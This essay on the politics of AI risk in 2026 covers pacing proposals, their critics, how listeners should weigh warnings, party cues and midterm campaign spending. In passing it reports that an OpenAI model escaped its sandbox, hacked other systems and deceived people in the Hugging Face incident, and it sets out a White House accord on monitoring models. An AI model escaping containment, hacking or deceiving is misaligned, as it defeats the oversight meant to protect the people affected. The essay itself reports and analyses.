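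The New Indian Express opinion article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that treats the AI race as a two-player game. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. Both players may pause, or both may race. In a third case, each would like to pause but fears that the other will cheat. In the fourth, which worries the tech right, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. In the model, the follower stops racing if it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if it runs short of chips. A larger advantage for the winner makes any agreement harder to reach, so politicians who say that the winner will take everything are describing the case in which a pause makes least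 sense.

### The cost of delay

An argument about AI safety can easily leave out people who die waiting for a cure. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths and that failing to prevent them was a form of murder. In *The Age of AI Anxiety*, Tran (2025) identifies the manifesto's two main themes as a moral imperative to build and competition between countries.

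The argument depends on how much a delay would lower the risk of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent a third of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then lead to about 20 million extra deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points (20 million divided by 8 billion). For people who put that probability at 10%, the delay is worth it if it removes more than a fortieth of the risk. For people who put it at 0.1%, the delay isn't worth it even if it removes all of the risk. All of these numbers are debatable, and the calculation leaves out future generations, whom many safety advocates count. It also assumes that a slowdown would postpone every benefit, although doctors and scientists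 could keep using existing systems.

Most people who warn about AI recognise that waiting has downsides, and Amodei describes these in more personal terms than Andreessen does. Those who warn and their critics disagree mainly about how great the danger is and whether developers would use the extra time well.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He complained that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (PBS, 2026). "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no other company would be as careful.

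Coxon also answered the charge that these warnings are marketing. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes him as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives tone down their language for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the charge is wrong about their motives. Two researchers still at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and Samuel Marks wrote that the more senior an AI developer's employees were, the more concerned they tended to be. Outsiders can't check what executives say in private, and people who choose to work at a company known for safety are probably more worried than most. But Coxon himself is unlikely to have been advertising for his employer, since he resigned and called it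 irresponsible weeks before its public share sale.

In reply, Anthropic said that its models had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. A spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that the industry needed "a lawful, verifiable way to work together" to pace the release of powerful models. TechCentral.ie reported this alongside the news that the company had refused to give its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to the British government's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing.

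Four days after the resignation, Amodei published a longer answer, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which begins with the benefits of AI. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then writes, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and gives two reasons. The first is that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

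Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing this whatever the others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said pacing did not mean halting. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. A slowdown in 2026 might give them an extra year or two to study systems that actually deceive and cheat.

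The essay is a conditional message, and Amodei expected trouble. He mentions that people have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture before.

### Replies to the essay

Other company heads agreed with Amodei within days. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis among Amodei's supporters. It also describes public reactions ranging from "this is a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" (initial public offering, a company's first public sale of shares) to calls to stop the technology entirely.

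Readers who suspected regulatory capture could find support in the plan. If all the leading companies slow down equally, the one in front keeps its lead. Amodei says that pacing would give the companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". They would also need the government's help to agree on limits, because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals. Both features are consistent with a cartel, but an honest designer of a slowdown would probably include them too, since companies won't join a scheme that ruins them. A better test would be whether the rules let a company that is behind, or one that doesn't exist yet, catch up by proving that its models are safe.

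Vice-President JD Vance did not repeat Sacks's accusation when he replied on the All-In Podcast, which Sacks helped to found. In remarks quoted in NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*, Vance said everyone he knew had told him that Amodei was "very earnest" and that the worry was "not about regulatory capture". He objected instead that Amodei was asking for a "one-world governance structure" to contain something his own company was making. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," Vance said. He also argued that caution about releasing a model was itself a harm, because Anthropic's newest models had put a hacking tool into the world while companies desperate to defend themselves couldn't get access to them.

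Unlike Trump, who had called the danger a hoax that week, Vance was willing to consider that it might be real. Some of Vance's opponents doubted that he meant it. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) called his position a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump.

A good reply to the demand that Anthropic simply stop is that a company can want a rule that binds everyone without believing that stopping alone would help. A fishing crew can sincerely want a quota for the whole fleet and still go out tomorrow, because staying in port alone won't save the fish. The reply works less well for a company at the front of the race, whose speed affects everyone else's. Amodei (2026) concedes in his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Altman rejected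 the argument altogether. He said that companies should not make their own responsibility conditional on that of others, according to Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian report that draws on The Guardian.

According to the same report, a week after his resignation Coxon now thought that going slower could reduce the risk to zero, though only with radical action. He also admitted that he found it hard to describe specific ways AI might kill everyone and needed to work on explaining this. Listeners who had heard only his first message may have concluded that the situation was hopeless.

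Dave Karpf, a media scholar who wants governments to hold technology companies to account, also granted that Amodei was sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. People who think Amodei runs his AI company responsibly see responsible leadership in it, and people who think he is a huckster see more salesmanship. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience but puts his commercial ambitions first. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes. In his view, every proposal in the essay benefits Anthropic, and the company can revise any that gets in its way.

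Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are backed by a government that can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators earn that much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth of it, they will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and failed to stop its fraud.

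Karpf makes a stronger case about the evaluators' independence than about the benefit to Anthropic. Amodei did want more than self-regulation. He had asked governments to make other companies admit evaluators too, and in November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on self-improvement. But such rules are easiest for a company that already follows them. To settle whether the plan is self-serving, a critic would have to find a measure that clearly reduces risk but burdens Anthropic more than its competitors, and see whether the company supports it.

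American accelerationists feared that any slowdown would help China, but Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's essay an attempt to "curb" China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. Both could find support for their fears in the essay, because Amodei wanted American companies to slow down and wanted to keep restricting China's supply of advanced chips. Alberto thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the American lead.

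The New Indian Express argues that those two aims pull against each other and that compliance would be hard to verify. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Amodei admits that companies might get around limits on what goes into training. An accelerationist can therefore accept everything he writes about the danger and still expect a global speed limit to slow only the countries that obey it.

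### The MisAnthropic Statement

Many safety advocates didn't believe that Anthropic was slowing down. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories write that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, although the company warns that people might lose control of such systems and that a few people might gain too much power from them. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its promises and lobbying for rules that suited it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The next day's share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

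The signatories rarely agree about AI. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and the leaders of PauseAI, a protest movement. Guillaume Verdon, who co-founded effective accelerationism as Beff Jezos, also signed, as did Émile Torres, one of that movement's fiercest critics. Another signatory is Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Two years earlier, From the New World had named him and Anthropic as good targets for an accelerationist boycott.

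One of the accusations is documented. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without adequate protections, even if that meant pausing while competitors carried on. In February 2026, the company dropped the promise to pause alone, as Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) explains. The word "quietly" in the statement is less fair, since Anthropic published the new version. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's effects on society, thought the company was merely dropping a "veneer of safety". In her view, it had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary errors and misuse.

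The accusation of racing depends on what Anthropic tells investors. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Tegmark says that the company's leaders warn in public of uncontrollable self-improving systems but boast to prospective investors that self-improvement is their "competitive advantage". Mint found a milder claim in the company's filing with the American securities regulator. The filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helps to build the next. Anthropic had not responded to The National before publication.

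In his November essay, Amodei denies that Anthropic is "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wants a "race to the top", in which a successful company's good practices pressure competitors to copy them. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The safety-minded blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and another towards superintelligence. He thinks even the best practices are inadequate, so improving them doesn't make up for the race to superintelligence. He also finds it frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with the great promise of AI.

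The signatories share the phrase "self-serving regulation" but disagree about what it means. To accelerationists like Sacks, it would mean that Anthropic wants rules that crush smaller companies. The Center for AI Safety means nearly the opposite. According to Mint, it alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken proposed laws in California and New York. Either side could cite SB 1047, since Anthropic first asked for a narrower bill and then supported it. The statement does not propose an alternative, so people who want no AI law and people who want a global ban could both sign it.

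### What a speaker's interest can show

Suspicion of Anthropic also unites people who didn't sign. The title of *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, an article in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, would suit Vance's reply to Amodei. But Vance wanted companies to fix their own products without asking the government for rules, while the magazine objects to leaving such decisions to private companies at all. Coxon's sympathisers would add that the danger is real and that someone must make all the companies stop.

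Verdon and Soares both conclude that Anthropic behaves inconsistently. Their agreement is some evidence for that conclusion, because they have different friends and fears and so are unlikely to merely share a prejudice. But they agree only about the company's conduct, and remain as divided as ever on whether AI could kill everyone. Exame also notes that the letter is not a technical test of Anthropic's models.

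A speaker's incentives affect how much listeners can learn from a warning. If Amodei would warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous, because warnings please investors or legislators, then his warning is no evidence that it is dangerous. A listener who concludes this should go back to what they believed before he spoke, but has no reason to become less worried than that. A warning can be true even if the speaker benefits from giving it, as when a smoke alarm company warns about fires.

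Many listeners still go from "he profits from saying this" to "it isn't true". Sacks encourages this inference by treating fear of AI as a product of Anthropic's strategy. Karpf and Vance avoid it by granting that Amodei is sincere and criticising his remedy. A third view is that sincerity makes things worse. Albergotti describes a debate in which Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but called the company's mission hypocritical, because a careful company that builds dangerous technology gives everyone else permission to build it.

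To learn about the danger itself, a listener can look for testimony that goes against the speaker's interests, or for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the speaker. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face although it had good reason to play the incident down, and an outside evaluator, METR, investigated what the agents had done. Amodei's forecast that a similar swarm could take over the internet within a year rests much more on his own judgement, and a listener who distrusts him can reasonably discount it. Even Anthropic's sales pitch counts as evidence. Companies are legally liable for false statements in a filing like the one that mentions a virtuous cycle, so Anthropic presumably believes that its models are speeding up the development of their successors. This acceleration is the first of the two reasons Amodei gave for slowing down.

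## How the speaker and the party change a warning's effect

Two people who start with the same opinion about AI can hear the same warning and reasonably end up with different opinions. One reason is that they trust the speaker to different degrees, and a short calculation shows how much that matters. The other is that they support different parties. Someone who knows nothing about the speaker may still know that their own side's leaders have called the danger real, or a hoax. The effect of party is harder to measure because researchers have studied it mostly on issues other than AI.

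### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false. A listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a catastrophic danger has odds of 1 to 9. After a warning, the rule gives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

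The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a listener who starts at 10% thinks the speaker is four times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real as when it is not, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, and the belief rises to 4 in 13, or about 31%. Another listener who starts at 10% may think the speaker would warn almost regardless, because warnings attract investors. With a ratio of 1.1, the odds become 1.1 to 9 and the belief rises to about 11%.

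Both listeners have calculated correctly but disagree about the speaker, and repeating the warning more loudly won't settle that disagreement. The ratio doesn't depend directly on whether the speaker profits. A warning from a company head who gains by giving it still has a ratio of 4 if he would have kept quiet had he seen no danger.

Adding speakers strengthens a warning only if they have separate reasons to speak. Three company heads signed the extinction statement of 2023. Suppose each signature was four times as likely if the warning was true as if it was false. If the three signatures were independent, a listener who gave the warning a 10% chance of being true should have raised that to about 88% (odds of 64 to 9). If all three signers had the same commercial motive, a listener who had seen one signature would have expected the other two, so they would add almost nothing.

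A warning can also change what the listener thinks of the speaker. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that the speaker is equally likely to be candid or a salesman. A candid speaker would give the warning 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it is not, while a salesman would give it 90% of the time either way. After hearing the warning, the listener should raise the chance of danger to about 15%, but lower the chance that the speaker is candid from 50% to about 22%. A listener who started with a 60% chance of danger should lower the chance that the speaker is candid only to about 38%. People who doubt the danger therefore lose more trust in those who warn about it, and have better reason to discount the next warning from the same person.

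Few people do these calculations, but they are a useful check on the common assumption that a listener who dismisses a warning must be biased or badly informed. They also give a reason to look for evidence that, whoever reports it, would be hard to explain if there were no danger.

### The Engagious dial tests

The research firm Engagious tried both kinds of evidence on conservatives and liberals. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned dials to rate a script about the risks of AI as they listened.

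The researchers thought they would need to start with problems people already worried about, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. In the first round, they supported the part about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, because these men run the companies that make the technology. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

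Between the rounds, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident became public. For the second script, the researchers replaced the three company heads with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Participants who might have dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering now had a real case to consider. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figure.

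The final script went from present problems (jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy) to Hugging Face, and from there to catastrophes that people might cause with AI, people using AI to control others, and AI as a threat in itself. It ended with six policies:

- the Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks;
- AI laboratories must report worrying incidents;
- companies must have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
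- the United States tightens export controls on AI chips;
- states may pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- citizens get more say over data centres.

According to Engagious, this sequence worked with men and women of both ideologies. But participants in the first round had supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants one of those policies passed may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could kill them.

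Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly. They preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting hold of chips. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to carry on, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

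The researchers also tested an opposing script of techno-optimistic claims. Participants did not believe many of its promises about health, longevity, food and the economy. They doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or serve as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. A committed optimist might have written a more convincing script, since the team testing this one was also behind the safety script.

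The researchers changed several things at once, so the tests don't prove that conservatives distrust technology executives but find actual incidents convincing. That explanation is plausible, because a hacking incident that its own developer admits to is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch. But the researchers also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which few users believed of themselves, with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The incident may have worked because it made the danger easy to picture. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to write four versions of one script, with and without the executives' names and with and without the incident, and assign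 people to them at random.

These were also focus groups, and Engagious does not publish the number of participants or name its client, so readers can't tell whether an organisation that campaigns for the six policies commissioned the work. The finding about conservatives is plausible and worth testing in an experiment, but these groups can't support a percentage. Party loyalty alone doesn't explain the finding, because Musk, one of the three men whose warnings failed, spent more on helping Republicans that year than almost anyone.

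### Party cues

Most people have little time to study AI policy, so it makes sense for them to borrow an opinion from someone they trust. The political scientist John Zaller built a theory of public opinion around this habit in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). When leaders of both parties agree, the people who follow politics most closely move towards the shared position. When the leaders disagree, these people divide most, because they know which side is theirs and reject arguments from the other. People who pay little attention to politics hardly notice the leaders' positions. In Pew's figures on AI, the most ideological members of each party moved furthest, which looks like the pattern Zaller describes when leaders disagree.

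Afzal and Omosun (2025), in *Who Gets to Come In?*, a paper on attitudes to immigration, review later work on these cues. People rely on them more when an issue is complex, when they know little about it, and when they feel the leader shares their beliefs. AI meets the first two conditions for nearly everyone. Afzal and Omosun also cite evidence that citizens often side against experts when a politician they like disputes the expert view, but they quote an older warning that nobody is sure how much people use these cues.

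In 2013, James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested when party matters more than argument. Participants read about oil drilling or the DREAM Act, a bill to help immigrants brought to the country as children. The researchers varied the strength of the arguments for and against, and told participants either that the parties were sharply polarised on the issue or that they were not. According to the summary by Pate, He and colleagues (2026) in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, participants moved towards their party's position, and rated its arguments as stronger, only when they had read that the parties were polarised. Otherwise they could still respond to the better argument. So merely telling people that AI has become a partisan fight may make them worse at judging a warning on its merits.

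Related experiments mostly agree. In one from 2014, which Pate and colleagues also summarise, participants read about a 2007 energy law. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation afterwards agreed more with their party, while those who expected to justify their opinion of the law answered like the control group. A 2016 experiment on tax cuts and a student bill found that both party endorsements and how much the proposal affected participants personally mattered. Druckman took part in most of this work, so the experiments aren't a set of independent replications. Pate and colleagues themselves repeated the experiments on ten language models, which did not respond as people had, so campaigners probably shouldn't rely on chatbots as a cheap way to test party cues.

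Leaders can move supporters in either direction. In 2017 Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used the fact that Donald Trump had taken both sides of many issues. They told some Republicans that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative, and both groups tended to follow him. In a later experiment, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) gave people persuasive messages on 24 policy issues, sometimes adding that the leader of their own party disagreed. The leader's view shifted opinions, but the messages were about as persuasive with it as without it. If a Republican hears a good argument for AI safety and then hears Trump's objection, both may therefore move them, leaving their opinion roughly where it began.

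### Protecting an identity

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposed an explanation for party differences that he calls identity-protective cognition. People may lose standing with friends, family or colleagues if they voice an opinion that group rejects, whereas their opinion on a national question has almost no effect on policy. According to Kahan, they therefore tend to interpret evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing.

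In a 2013 experiment, Kahan and colleagues showed people a small table of numbers that was easy to misread. Some participants were told that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that they showed what happened to crime in cities that banned concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin cream table correctly. On handguns, they were much more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, and the partisan gap was widest among the most numerate. If the same applied to AI, better education about the technology might drive the parties further apart.

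Replications of the experiment have had mixed results, with stronger support for partisan misreading than for the extra effect of skill with numbers. Part of the misreading also has an innocent explanation. A person who has good reason to believe that handgun bans fail will suspect an error in a table that shows them succeeding, and will check it more carefully. Likewise, a Republican who has usually found Trump right and Democrats wrong may give his words a high likelihood ratio and theirs a low one, which looks the same as loyalty from the outside even if the person has no wish to protect their side.

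How to persuade conservatives depends on why they discount a warning. If they distrust the speaker, a source they trust more or a documented incident should help. If they would lose friends by believing the warning, they need to see other conservatives believe it first.

### How climate change became a party issue

Climate change shows how deeply parties can divide over a scientific question, and how long that division can take to develop. In 1988, the Republican presidential candidate George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". As president, he signed the United Nations' climate convention in 1992, and the Senate approved it with little opposition.

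The division over global warming grew once it was clear that acting on it would cost money. In 1997, months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries such as China. Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks paid for campaigns that cast doubt on the science. Al Gore, the Democratic vice-president who helped to negotiate Kyoto, later became the best-known advocate for action. Gallup found in 1997 that Republicans and Democrats were within a few points of each other on whether the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the gap was more than 30 points.

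Republican leaders were still divided then. John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008, supported a limit on emissions with tradable permits. In 2009 only eight Republicans in the House voted for such a bill, and after the 2010 elections few of the party's national candidates would defend one.

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula give more weight to Democratic politicians' messages than to the industry's campaign, which many accounts of this history blame for Republican doubt about climate change. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), they analysed decades of news coverage and found that messages from Democratic politicians were much more common than sceptical ones from Republicans, and that Republican doubt tended to grow after the Democratic messages. If they are right, Republican voters may have formed their views on climate change partly by seeing that Democrats cared about it.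 An AI safety campaign that celebrates each new Democratic supporter could make Republicans more sceptical in the same way.

Some of the conditions that divided the parties on climate change also hold for AI. The main remedies involve government regulation, which many Republicans dislike, and the fear of restraining America while China carries on is almost the same as in 1997. National leaders began to send opposite signals in 2026. But the heads of several leading AI companies give the warnings themselves, so the industry is not united in denial. The harms are also easier to notice than a slow rise in temperature, since a voter can see a data centre or read about a hacked company. About half of Republicans thought in September that AI was developing too fast. The partisan gap on climate took more than a decade to open, so the small gaps in current polls do not prove that AI will avoid a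 similar divide.

### Trump's statements and the accord

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump wrote on his social network that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that Amodei was "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and reports his claim that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails* (Schwartz, 2026) reports a second post, in which he compared fears about AI safety to the allegations behind his first-term impeachment and wrote that regulation could bankrupt the industry.

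Trump offered his supporters little evidence about AI here. He presented the warnings as more false accusations by his enemies, a kind of claim his supporters already knew, and he named a villain. Vice-President JD Vance was milder, telling reporters the same day that there were "obviously risks to AI", but that companies begging for regulation felt to him like a "Trojan horse".

Leading Democrats were on the other side. EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail* reports that Barack Obama had urged his party the week before to develop an AI plan covering safety, jobs and children. Kamala Harris went further that Monday and called for a responsible slowdown, new laws, a federal oversight body and an international agreement that included China. A voter who followed the news in mid-September would very likely have known where each party stood.

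Two weeks later the signal became confusing. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what he calls "Super Intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
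2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, but its signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

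A Republican who wants to follow Trump can now defend either dismissing warnings about AI or taking them seriously. Trump's posts imply that sensible people needn't worry about AI taking over, while what he signed implies that companies must watch their models closely because the models might hack something. One way to reconcile the two is to say that the risks are real but Trump and the companies have them under control. Safety advocates can reasonably tell conservative audiences that the president has already endorsed outside audits, and ask only that Congress make them compulsory.

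No poll shows which signal Republicans received. AP-NORC finished its interviews on 28 September, the day before the signing.

### The missing experiment

The obvious way to test how the speaker or party affects people's responses is an experiment that attaches Trump's name, or a party's, to a position on AI regulation. No well-known experiment of this kind seems to have been published, although it is easy to overlook a study in such a new field.

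The nearest substitute for a direct test is an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024). The paper tested whether people would excuse their own side by telling some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans. In a group of 1,477 respondents who strongly preferred the Republican Party, about 41% agreed that developers should immediately stop developing, training and using powerful AI systems for the time being. On a scale from 1 (a strong focus on safety) to 7 (a strong focus on innovation), the same group averaged 3.1, slightly on the side of safety. But participants did not learn where either party stood on regulating AI.

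Survey evidence is weaker still. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compares Germany and the United States on what AI systems should be prevented from producing. Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats favoured all four kinds of restriction more than supporters of other parties did, which matches what their politicians say. The researchers infer from this that leaders shape opinion. But politicians could equally be repeating what their voters think, or older values could explain the views of both.

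Researchers could use the events of September 2026 to run a good experiment without deceiving anyone, because Trump really took both positions. They could randomly assign 3,000 Republicans to read his "hoax" post, his accord or something unrelated, then ask them all about compulsory audits. Barber and Pope's results suggest that the first two groups' opinions would move in opposite directions. Adding a factual account of the Hugging Face attack to half of the texts would show whether the account still persuades people who have just heard from their own leader.

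### What AI-funded groups told voters

The midterm campaign showed what professionals with large budgets thought would work, though it was not an experiment. Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, campaigned over AI policy. Leading the Future, which Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped fund, wanted light federal rules. Public First, which is unrelated to the London polling firm of the same name, wanted stricter rules and received $20 million from Anthropic.

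Neither group talked much about AI to voters. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes Leading the Future's first ads, which supported Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas. They presented him as a "Trump conservative" and mentioned only "American technology investment" in the race with China. By June 2026 the two networks had spent more than $37 million, and *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found most of their advertising generic. In one ad, the narrator quoted Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman in Utah. Another said Val Hoyle, a Democrat in Oregon, was "standing up to big pharma".

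Maloy, a Republican, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, and Public First, a group that wants more AI safety, supported her. Her backers recommended her by quoting Trump, months before he called the worry about AI safety a hoax. Their messages used party cues and left out the policy.

The most striking example was the attack on Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. He had worked for Palantir, a data company that supplies ICE, the federal immigration agency. A Leading the Future affiliate told Democrats that ICE ran on his technology, according to WTOP News' *Cómo están influyendo Palantir y el dinero de la IA* (2026). Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's backers. Bores replied that he had resigned over the ICE contract and that the people who profited from it were now using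 the money to lie about him.

He lost in June. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Since his opponents attacked him over immigration, his defeat is very weak evidence of how Manhattan Democrats feel about AI safety.

Candidates were much more willing to talk about data centres. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported about $22 million of advertising on the subject for Republicans and $21 million for Democrats between January and August. Both sides made largely the same argument, that data centres get too many tax breaks and push up electricity bills. Michael Franz, who tracks political advertising, told NPR that Democrats could add environmental concerns while Republicans could criticise big corporations and an uncaring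 system. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) put the total at $173 million by the end of October.

Democrats also attacked the technology industry more broadly. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found such advertising in 136 races for Congress or governor, compared with two ads between 2020 and 2024. Most of the ads linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and a few warned about the dangers of AI itself. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the big technology companies, treats the number of races as proof that the message works, because campaigns test messages before they buy airtime. The tests suggest that the message appealed to people, but AI-funded groups presumably tested their ads too, and those ads were about Trump and drug companies.

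### The results

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Public First spent about $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and NDTV Profit reported that 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races still uncalled. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) adds that both networks largely withdrew from direct support in the general election. But a group linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham in a close race in South Carolina, and she lost, though Trump had won the state by 18 points.

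Campaign spending didn't reliably win candidates' agreement on policy either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Trump's main argument for speed seems to have done poorly. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" did not resonate "at all in places that it really needed to". She is fairly credible because her clients would have preferred the opposite conclusion. Still, she was explaining an election a day or so after her party had lost almost everywhere, and any of its slogans could have been blamed for that result.

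Democrats have used the AI industry's own warnings against it. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that AI risks human extinction. He treated the warning as a reason to distrust the company heads, and listeners can accept that without deciding how likely extinction is.

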